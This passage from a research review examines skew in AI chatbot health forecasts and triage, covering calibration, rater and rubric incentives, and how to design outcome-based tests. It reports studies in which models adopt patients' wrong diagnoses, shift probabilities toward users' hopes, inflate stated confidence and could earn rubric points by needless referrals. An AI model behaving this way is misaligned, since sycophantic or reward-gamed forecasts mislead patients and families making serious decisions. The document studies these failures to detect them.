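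Stating the right ratio still doesn't guarantee the right advice, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A hospital can work around this by deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, then choosing the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of mistakes in its own reviewed cases. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its scores and actual risk stays stable.

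Work on automated decisions outside medicine shows how often thresholds fail when developers skip this step or do it carelessly. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, set thresholds for tasks such as blocking harmful messages, where the share of harmful items among those let through had to stay below a limit. Simple methods, such as using the limit itself as the threshold, exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. A method that required statistical evidence before accepting a threshold exceeded the limit in 7.8%.

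### How over-triage and under-triage can both be true

Errors at either end of a triage scale can go only one way. A system can't over-triage a patient who belongs in the emergency department, or under-triage one who should stay at home. A system that favours the middle of the scale will therefore seem not cautious enough in a test of emergencies and too cautious in a test of minor complaints. The table applies ChatGPT Health's two error rates to three hypothetical tests of 100 cases each.

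| Emergencies | Home-care cases | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 41 | 13 |
| 50 | 50 | 26 | 32 |
| 5 | 95 | 3 | 62 |

The system is the same in every row, but it would look dangerous on the first test and alarmist on the last. The mix of cases also affects accuracy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so a system that always recommended it would have scored 50%.

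The same answers can also show widespread over-triage or few unnecessary emergency referrals, depending on how an error is defined. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of the home-care cases on the four-level scale, but none of those errors counts as a false alarm in the yes-or-no analysis, because the advice was to see a doctor rather than go to the emergency department.

Real differences between systems and patients remain after allowing for this. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* tested three models on whether cancer patients with various symptoms could safely stay at home. The models never downgraded an urgent case, but for patients on combined treatment they tended to recommend immediate or same-day assessment of milder complaints that needed only a review within 24 hours. The patients' cancer treatment may have made any symptom look more serious.

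For respiratory questions, the direction of the triage skew depended on the model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 150 responses from each of three systems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 and over-triaged 8, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 14 and over-triaged 10, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11. In each system's 50 responses to high-risk cases, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok.

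A signed score can summarise whether errors lean towards over-triage or under-triage if the test reports the score separately for each level of urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbered the four levels from 1 to 4 and subtracted the correct level from the chosen one, so positive values mean over-triage. It also asked the chatbots to rate their confidence. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency and in 96% of answers overall, so a user couldn't have relied on the rating as a warning.

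Over-triage and under-triage can both do harm, and how their harms compare depends on the setting. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that over-triage diverts scarce resources and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse patient outcomes. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, accounts for differences in setting by scoring the same decisions under three sets of penalties. One set, for places with plenty of room for referrals, gives a penalty of 50 for treating an emergency locally. Another, for places where the large hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for sending them a patient who could have been treated locally.

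Which of two systems is better can depend on the costs assigned to their errors. Suppose one system misses 2 emergencies and makes 20 unnecessary referrals, while another misses 6 and makes 5. If a miss costs 50 and an unnecessary referral costs 1, the first system is better, with a total cost of 120 compared with 305. If a miss costs 10 and an unnecessary referral costs 8, the second is better, with a total of 100 compared with 180.

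## How training, users' hopes and wording can tilt a forecast

The hospital studies found that models often overstated risks, but they couldn't establish why. A skew could come from the text a model learned from, the people or rubrics that graded its answers, what the user wrote, or the words around the number. Most evidence on these causes comes from tasks other than forecasting, such as diagnosis and exam questions.

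### Training text

Survivors have more time to write about an illness than people who die of it. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with a cancer survive for five years, each survivor writes ten posts about it, and each of the other patients writes one. Survivors would write 100 of the 190 posts, or 53%, despite being only 10% of the patients. A model that learned survival rates by counting such posts would be far too optimistic. Medical journals can also make a model too optimistic, because researchers and editors publish successful trials more readily than failed ones.

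Other training text tilts forecasts towards alarm. Drug leaflets list rare but serious side effects, and health websites tell people with ordinary symptoms to see a doctor in case the cause is dangerous.

Both effects are plausible, but neither has been shown for forecasts. *OptimismBench* compares base and chat models, but its paired-sum score can't detect optimism. To isolate either effect, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and compare their forecasts with outcomes.

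### What raters reward

Patients seem to think better of doctors who sound hopeful. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a doctor made five empathetic statements to a woman who had already had several lines of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. One doctor explained that there were no further treatment options, while the other added vague remarks about possible future treatments if she grew stronger.

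On a compassion scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the more hopeful doctor had a median score of 15 and the less hopeful doctor had a median of 23. Of the 100 patients, 57 preferred the more hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference. The more hopeful doctor seemed trustworthy to 63 patients and the other to 39. Patients tended to favour whichever doctor they saw second, but the trial balanced the order of the videos, so this doesn't explain the result.

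A similar taste among the people who compare chatbot answers could make a model more optimistic. Developers often use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score R. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If raters chose the hopeful answer 57 times and the other answer 22 times, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores would be ln(57/22) = 0.95. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, this training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the hopeful answer by e^(0.95/β). A chatbot that started at even odds would give the hopeful answer 72% of the time with β = 1, 87% with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Training with a weak penalty can therefore turn a moderate preference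 among raters into nearly uniform behaviour.

This calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in hopefulness and that training fully succeeds. The hopeful doctor in the trial never gave a number, so the trial doesn't show that patients would rather hear 45% than a correct 30%. Paid raters may also have different preferences from people with advanced cancer.

Learning the outcome may weaken the preference for optimism. In a follow-up, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome* (2018), patients read that the case had ended badly. Their ratings of the doctors' compassion didn't change, but they became less likely to choose the more optimistic doctor for themselves or their families. People who rate chatbot answers seldom get to revise their ratings after learning the outcome.

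Raters may favour answers that match their expectations, according to earlier research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Cancer patients would therefore probably favour optimistic forecasts. *Determinants of patient–oncologist prognostic discordance in advanced cancer* (Gramling, Fiscella and Xing, 2016) found that most patients gave a more optimistic survival forecast than their oncologists did.

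Reward models also prefer answers that state high confidence. This bias is better documented, but it doesn't favour good news. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. Chatbots trained on preferences also stated higher confidence than the same models had before that training.

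These results concern a model's confidence in its own answers. If the bias extended to forecasts about patients, it would probably make them more extreme, turning 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%. Survival forecasts would then be too pessimistic for hospice patients, most of whom die soon, and too optimistic for people having minor surgery.

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways. One was to change the reward to

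r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence now raises the reward for a better-than-average answer and lowers it for a worse one. Both methods improved calibration on questions with known answers. For a survival forecast, r would have to reflect whether the patient lived, which raters can't judge from the text.

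### Grading rubrics

Developers also grade health answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points. Suppose a rubric adds R points for urging emergency care when the patient needs it and subtracts P points for urging it when the patient doesn't. By the earlier formula for the action threshold, urging care then raises the expected score whenever the risk exceeds P / (P + R), even if the rubric's writers never meant to set a threshold. If R is 10 and P is 2, the threshold is about 17%. If the rubric has no penalty for false alarms, urging care raises the expected score at any risk above zero.

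HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, includes a set on emergency referrals. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conversations in which the need for emergency care depended on further facts. The clear cases are almost evenly split, so the mix of conversations doesn't favour alarm by itself. The scoring could still favour it, and checking would require adding up the points for urging care and the penalties for false alarms across the set.

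In a study by You and colleagues, five models classified these conversations and raised few false alarms, each labelling between none and six of the 134 non-emergencies as emergencies. That is reassuring about the models' judgement in this format, but it doesn't show what they would advise in an ordinary answer graded by a rubric. They could also label doubtful cases "conditional".

Other rubrics have criteria that encourage urgency and criteria that discourage it. An example in *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls for urgent language when an older patient with high blood pressure has chest pain and sweating at night, which is sensible for that patient. *LiveMedBench* (2026), whose criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points, counts unnecessary emergency referrals for minor conditions as errors.

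Rubrics can affect a model's behaviour when developers use them as rewards in training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this with a reusable list of criteria, including one for suggesting that the user consult a healthcare provider. If training applied that criterion to every question, a model could earn points by recommending a doctor to people who don't need one. This would skew the advice, but not necessarily the stated probability.

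A rubric could also miss a skewed forecast. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well rubrics distinguished original answers from versions containing made-up information. Longer rubrics produced fewer tied scores but weren't significantly better at telling the two apart. If a correct forecast of 30% were changed to 45%, the answer could similarly keep its full score unless a criterion checked the number.

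### What the user believes, hopes and fears

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy with 50 requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused 21, so it complied with at most 29 (58%).

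The models could match the drugs' names when asked, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. These models are old, and a request to write something false differs from a sincere question about the future.

Newer models still adopt wrong diagnoses that users argue for, though less often than many older and smaller ones. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in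 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Sonnet never adopted the diagnosis, while Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations and Gemma 3 27B in 50%.

Pressure also changed answers in ways the patient hadn't asked for. In the test with close alternatives, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, far more often than it adopted the patient's suggestion. A simulated patient who only expressed doubt got the diagnosis changed more often than most of those who proposed one of their own. If models treat forecasts the same way, pushback could make the forecasts more erratic as well as shift them towards the user's view.

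A model that gives way to a user isn't always making a mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research by Fanous and colleagues in which models answering medical and mathematical questions gave way to the user in 58.2% of cases but went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

Training a model to sound kind can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on answers rewritten to sound warmer, with the content meant to stay the same (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). On medical exam questions, the models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The average increase across four tests was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Mentioning high or low stakes made no difference to the increase.

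Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, neutral answers. Their error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points, so the warm style probably caused the warm models' extra errors. The experiment shows that warmth can reduce accuracy. But because a wrong exam answer is neither good nor bad news, it doesn't show whether a warm model would give a sad user an overly hopeful forecast.

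In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test that uses probabilities. They asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with another person's belief that the outcome would occur, and then with the same belief introduced by "I believe". One of the three tasks was to forecast how a partly finished conversation would end. The others concerned morality and cultural norms, and the main results combine all three.

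The table applies the average shifts in log-odds to a forecast of 30%, to show how large they are.

| Model | No opinion | Another person believes it will happen | The user believes it will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 39% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 29% | 58% |

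GPT-4o mini shifted its forecasts almost as much for another person's opinion as for the user's, so it may have been treating opinions as evidence. The two Llama models raised their forecasts only when the belief was the user's, which looks much more like sycophancy. Further training of the smallest model cut the gap between its shifts for the user's opinion and for another person's by up to 90%. The training reduced the total shift much less, because the model began to shift further for the other person's opinion.

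Sycophancy can also make a forecast more accurate by accident. Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate what each forecast should have been, given the model's other stated probabilities. Moving towards the user's belief usually reduced the error if the forecast was already too low, but increased it if the forecast was already too high. Similarly, if a model's prognosis is too pessimistic, moving it towards an optimistic patient's belief could make it more accurate.

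A man who believes he is recovering may have noticed that he feels stronger, which is a reason to raise the forecast. Expressions of hope or fear, such as "I so hope he lives" or "I'm terrified he'll die", are almost no evidence about the patient's condition, so they shouldn't change the forecast. A brief search found no study that measured how either remark changes a stated medical probability.

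Some studies come close to testing whether patients' hopes and fears tilt a forecast. Manoranjan and colleagues included an anxious simulated patient and one who avoided frightening diagnoses, but both argued for diagnoses the researchers had assigned. The avoidant patient could therefore end up arguing for a diagnosis worse than the true one. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients ask questions such as "What if it's a brain tumor?" while pressing for a treatment, so the study tests the AI's advice rather than its forecast.

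A patient's fear could skew an answer without changing any probability in it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. It argues that a model may accept the patient's view of the threat and list improbable ways the infection could have happened. Even if each item is accurate, the list could make the danger seem real. Nobody has yet tested this clinical argument with measurements.

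### How a correct 30% can sound like good news

Suppose that the father from the first section has a 30% chance of living at least three months, and that patients like him die at a constant rate. Then all the statements in the table are true.

| What the family reads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "He has a 70% chance of dying within three months." | Some patients live much longer |
| "Nearly one in three patients is alive after three months." | More than two in three have died |
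| "Average survival is about two and a half months." | Half die within seven and a half weeks |
| "One patient in ten lives almost six months." | Nine in ten don't |
| "Some patients live for more than a year." | Fewer than one in 100 do |

A family that reads only the last line might put off calling a hospice, even though the model's estimate was right and the answer contained nothing false. Comparing the 30% estimate with outcomes would show no skew.

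People can make different decisions when the same odds are stated as chances of survival or chances of death. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried an immediate risk of death, and people found it more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying.

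Words such as "likely" are even easier to misunderstand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. In the small cancer pilot described earlier, it meant more than 75%. A 60% chance of recovery is therefore "likely" only by the intelligence agencies' definition. European drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of users, which may surprise readers who think "common" means that most people get it.

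"Unlikely to live three months" would be a fair summary of the father's 30% chance. "There's a real chance he'll still be here" is also defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean 50% or more. Graders who check only for accuracy might accept both.

Leaving out the number can also mislead patients. The hospice doctors in Chicago would sometimes have given no figure, even to a patient who insisted on one. Without a figure, patients have to rely on their own expectations, which the study by Gramling and colleagues suggests are often more hopeful than their oncologists'.

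Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be skewed as a set if a chatbot answers some questions and not others. Of the 100 patients in the first section, 50 frail ones had a 20% chance of survival and 50 stronger ones had a 60% chance. If a chatbot gave a number only to the stronger group, its average forecast would be 60%, although only 40% of all the patients survived. Its mean signed error would still be zero, because 60% is correct for everyone who received a number. Researchers would miss this skew if they left unanswered questions out of the analysis.

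*OptimismBench* shows that the wording of a question can tilt a model's forecast. It is much less clear how chatbots phrase the answer and what patients then believe.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that discourage comforting distortions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for calibrated confidence and rules out white lies and false impressions deliberately created through selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, but it shouldn't mislead people or be deliberately vague. Telling the father's family only that some patients live for more than a year would break these rules if the aim was to make his chances seem better.

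The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to be sycophantic. They say the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. They also tell models to express uncertainty where it matters, and rank a confident wrong answer below a hedged one and below no answer.

These rules state what the companies want, but the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna show that their models don't always resist a user's mistaken belief. The rules also deal mainly with how a model reports its conclusions, so a model that honestly put the father's chances at 60% would be following them even if the right figure was 30%.

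## How to design a test that would detect the skew

Most studies so far leave open at least two explanations for any skew they found. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time while keeping the medical evidence the same.

For the question "What is the chance that I'm pregnant?", the table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

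| Explanation | Missing a pregnancy becomes more costly | The user hopes for a pregnancy instead of dreading it | The question asks about not being pregnant | An ordinary reply replaces a bare number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | No change | No change | The two answers add up to 100% | Readers infer the same wrong chance |
| Shading for unequal costs | Stated chance rises | Stated chance falls, if dread suggested that a miss would be costly | The two answers add up to 100% | Readers infer the shaded chance |
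| Pleasing the user | No change | Stated chance rises | The two answers add up to 100% | The shift remains and may grow |
| Agreeing with the question's wording | No change | No change | Both answers are too high and add up to more than 100% | The lean remains |
| Skewed wording of a correct estimate | No change | No change | The bare numbers add up to 100% | The bare number is right, but readers of the reply infer a wrong chance |

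The signed regression described earlier tests the cost column, and the paired-sum score tests the question-wording column. Neither a wrong belief nor a perfect forecast produces a change in any column, so researchers can detect a wrong belief only by checking forecasts against outcomes.

### Two users who want opposite things

Suppose two women ask a chatbot how likely they are to be pregnant. Both say that they are 29, have regular 28-day cycles and had a condom break two days before they expected to ovulate. The only difference is that one says she hopes she is pregnant and the other says she dreads it. If these feelings are not evidence of pregnancy, any consistent difference between the answers is an effect of valence, meaning whether the outcome would be good or bad for the user.

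Pregnancy suits this test because it is good news for one user and bad news for the other. Few medical outcomes are like that. Tumour growth, for example, is bad news for every patient. Researchers who need more scenarios could use paternity tests, medical examinations for military service, or disputes in which both sides ask about the same ruling.

Asking for both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't separates the effect of the user's hopes from a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question names. In this invented example, the true chance of the event is 20%. The model adds 5 points to the outcome named in the question and shifts its forecast 4 points towards the outcome the user wants.

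| User | Stated chance of being pregnant | Stated chance of not being pregnant | Midpoint for pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for a pregnancy | 29% | 81% | 24% |
| Dreads a pregnancy | 21% | 89% | 16% |

Calculating the midpoint as in the section on success and failure removes the lean. The 8-point difference between the two women's midpoints is the effect of valence. The paired-sum score doesn't detect this effect because it is +10 for both women.

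The hardest part is making sure that the user's hope is not itself evidence about the outcome. A woman who wants a child may have timed intercourse to conceive, and one who dreads pregnancy may have taken emergency contraception, so a model that gave the first woman a higher chance of pregnancy could be reasoning well. The prompt should therefore state everything the user's wish could have influenced, including the dates of intercourse, the contraception used and anything taken afterwards.

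It also helps if each woman's wish began after the intercourse, because then it can't have affected what happened. For example, both women might say that they had intercourse last week and got a job offer yesterday. One now wants a baby because the job offers generous leave, and the other doesn't because it involves travel.

As a further check, a doctor can ask about the same woman and mention her hope as part of the record. If the forecast shifts as much for the doctor as for the woman herself, the model is probably using the hope as evidence. If it shifts only when the woman asks, the shift is probably sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues made a similar comparison by attributing an opinion either to the user or to someone else. They expected some sycophancy even in the second case, because a prompt that mentions only one opinion may suggest that the user shares it.

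Two effects could also cancel out. A model might raise its estimate for the hopeful woman to please her, and raise it equally for the other woman because an unnoticed pregnancy would harm her more. The answers would match, and researchers would wrongly conclude that neither effect existed. To separate the effects, researchers can write two versions of each woman's prompt that differ in the harm a wrong answer could do. In one, the woman is due to start a medicine tonight that harms a developing baby. In the other, she will take a test next week, and nothing depends on the answer before then. A cautious model should give a higher chance in the first version, whatever the woman hopes.

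The test also needs neutral versions, because adding any sentence can change a model's answer. A third user should give the same details plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length, as Yamin and colleagues did when they removed the costs from a prompt. If the neutral answer is 20%, the hopeful woman's 24% and the other woman's 16% are equal shifts. If the neutral answer is 16%, only hope had an effect. In longer conversations, a neutral follow-up question serves the same purpose. Manoranjan and colleagues used one to check how far diagnoses changed just because the conversation continued.

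Someone should also check that the scenarios work as intended. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, an emergency physician reviewed 350 cases and found 7 in which a disease meant to be unrelated to the correct diagnosis was closer to it than planned. For the pregnancy scenarios, a fertility doctor could look for details that make one woman's chance of pregnancy higher than the other's.

Equal answers to both women don't show that the forecast is right. A model that gave each of them a 45% chance when the true chance was 20% would pass this test.

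### Forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome

Researchers need real outcomes to find errors that all users share. They should enrol consecutive patients, meaning every eligible patient in order of arrival, so that nobody can pick the memorable cases. They should record the chatbot's forecast with the date and exact model version, then seal it until the outcome is known. If the chatbot refuses to give a forecast, they should keep the patient in the study and record the question as unanswered.

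The gold standard for testing forecasters is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), but waiting for the outcomes can take months or years. Researchers therefore often ask about past events as if they were still in the future. The paper describes several ways this can leak the answer.

The way researchers choose test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a 2025 test because its answer was known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had died. A model that knew the date of the test could therefore deduce that the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and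 at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced in a similar way.

Hospital data can also skew a test if researchers keep only the patients whose outcome is known. Suppose they ask in October whether patients admitted in July survived for six months. The only outcomes known by then are deaths, so every patient in the study will have died, and even an excellent forecaster would look far too optimistic. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which researchers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test, which in this example means waiting until January.

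Answers can also leak through the patient's record. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through information unavailable at the time of the forecast from leakage through a model's training. A discharge summary written after doctors switched to comfort care would be the first kind. Researchers need to rebuild the record exactly as it stood when the question was asked.

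Leakage through training is harder to rule out, because developers' published cutoff dates are unreliable. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. They note that it could have guessed, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November meeting. The safest choice is to use patients whose outcomes occurred after the model's release, and to turn off web search or restrict it to a fixed archive.

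If researchers have to use older cases, they can test whether the model has memorized the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, describes probes in which a model gets only a date and must state an outcome it could have learned only from later text. A medical version would give the hospital and admission date but no clinical details. A model that was not trained on the outcomes may still do better than chance, for example by predicting survival in an ordinary ward, where most patients survive. Comparing versions of the same model with earlier and later training cutoffs helps separate this general knowledge from memory.

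Leakage tends to hide skew, as it did in Spiro's study of Metaculus questions, because remembered answers are usually right.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. A test for skew also needs the mean signed error, overall and at different levels of predicted risk.

Mistakes in the outcome data can also skew the test's result in one direction. If half the patients die and the hospital's records miss 4% of those deaths, the recorded death rate is 48%, and a perfect forecaster would appear 2 percentage points too pessimistic.

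### Patients who drop out of sight

Researchers often lose contact with some patients, or end a study while others are still alive. Statisticians call these patients' survival times censored, because they know only that each patient lived at least until the last contact. The simplest way to avoid censoring is to ask the AI for the chance of surviving to a fixed date, and to follow every patient until that date or their death.

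If some patients are still lost, how researchers handle them can reverse the apparent skew. Suppose 100 patients enter a study, ten die in the first month, and the researchers then lose contact with 20. Of the remaining 70, 14 die by the end of the third month. The table shows how an average forecast of 74% survival would look.

| Treatment of the 20 lost patients | Estimated three-month survival | Apparent error |
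|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 56/80 = 70% | 4 points too optimistic |
| Count them as alive | 76/100 = 76% | 2 points too pessimistic |
| Combine the monthly survival rates | 90/100 × 56/70 = 72% | 2 points too optimistic |

The last row uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the chances of surviving each successive period. It assumes that patients who dropped out had the same later risk of death as those who stayed. That would be wrong if many dropped out because they were dying and moved to a hospice elsewhere. Researchers can check death registers, or report how the result changes if the missing patients did much better or worse than the others.

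### When a gloomy forecast makes itself come true

Outcomes can mislead even when researchers know all of them. If doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw life support, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. This is common after cardiac arrest. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, doctors withdraw life support from 40% to 80% of comatose survivors in the United States.

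*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler et al., 2025) studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation. 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so their chances with continued full treatment are uncertain. The table shows how a forecaster who gave every patient a 30% chance of recovery would appear under different assumptions.

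| Assumption about the 1,431 patients | Recovery rate | Apparent error of a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None would have recovered | 25.9% | 4 points too optimistic |
| 5% would have recovered | 28.9% | 1 point too optimistic |
| Leave them out | 64.6% | 35 points too pessimistic |
| All would have recovered | 85.8% | 56 points too pessimistic |

To narrow this range, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the uncertain cases, usually three or four to a case. According to the abstract, 63.8% of the patients "were believed to have had a chance of recovery", meaning that at least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more. All the reviewers of a case did so in only 15.9% of cases, and the median estimate was below 1%. For the average forecast, assuming that none of these patients would have recovered is therefore probably much closer to the truth than leaving them out.

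The experts could still have been too gloomy, since they knew the patients had died and may have learned their expectations from hospitals that often withdraw treatment. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides some support for their judgment. It reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite poor test results. But families and doctors may have had particular reasons to continue treatment in those cases, so these patients may differ from those who died after treatment was withdrawn.

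*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. In a test for skew, this weighting causes a milder version of the problem caused by leaving patients out, because patients whom doctors considered worth treating have more influence on the result.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that a forecast can harm patients while appearing to improve. In their example, a hospital restricts radiotherapy for end-stage cancer to the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter lives on average, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better.

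As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of living six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 20% without it. A model trained on data from when everyone had radiotherapy correctly forecasts 60% and 40%. Once the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of every 100 of them die within six months, but the c-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

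The mean signed error is misleading too. The model's average forecast is still 50%, but only 40% of all patients now survive, so the model appears 10 points too optimistic. A more pessimistic model that had wrongly given the second group a 20% chance from the start would now appear perfectly calibrated.

Conversely, if a chatbot correctly warns of a high risk and doctors prevent the death, the warning will look pessimistic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it can't have improved their treatment decisions. If the model had changed treatment enough to change outcomes, its old forecasts would no longer fit. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and it concerns only treatment decisions, so a family can still use a calibrated forecast to decide when to fly home.

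A test for skew should keep the chatbot's forecasts from patients and staff until the outcome is known, so that the forecasts can't influence treatment. Doctors' own expectations can still influence it, but researchers can limit this by agreeing on rules for withdrawing treatment. The protocol for one cardiac-arrest trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, forbids withdrawal because of an expected poor outcome until a specialist has assessed the patient, at least 72 hours after the patient joined the trial. Exceptions include advance directives and irreversible organ failure.

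The question must also specify the treatment. "What is his chance of leaving hospital alive if life support continues?" and "What is his chance with the care this hospital usually provides?" can have very different correct answers. Researchers can test the second forecast against ordinary outcome records, but they can't test the first that way for patients whose life support was stopped.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that once a hospital starts to use the forecasts, the best test of their effect is a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers give randomly chosen clinicians access to the forecasts, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have access. Such a trial could show that a chatbot harms patients, but it would not by itself show whether skew was the reason.

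### How many patients and how many pairs

A test can miss a real skew if it is too small. A common aim is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a skew of a given size and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The approximate number of patients is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (size of skew)²

For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Detecting a 5-point mean error therefore takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 patients, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

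When a test compares two versions of the same prompt, n is the number of pairs and the variance is the variance of the differences within pairs. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 2-point shift takes 7.84 × 10² / 2² = 196 pairs.

| Skew to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 10-point mean error, event rate 50% | 196 patients |
| 5-point mean error, event rate 50% | 784 patients |
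| 1-point mean error, event rate 2.6% | 1,985 patients |
| 2-point shift, differences with a standard deviation of 10 | 196 pairs |
| 1-point shift, differences with a standard deviation of 10 | 784 pairs |

The hospital in the earlier example had 200 patients and a death rate of 25%. A study of that size would detect a true 5-point skew only about 37% of the time. Failing to find skew in such a study is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

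The test needs fewer patients when the forecasts rank patients well, because the forecasts then explain some of the variation in outcomes. If half the patients have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk, and the forecasts separate the two groups, the unexplained variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the number of patients needed falls from 784 to about 500.

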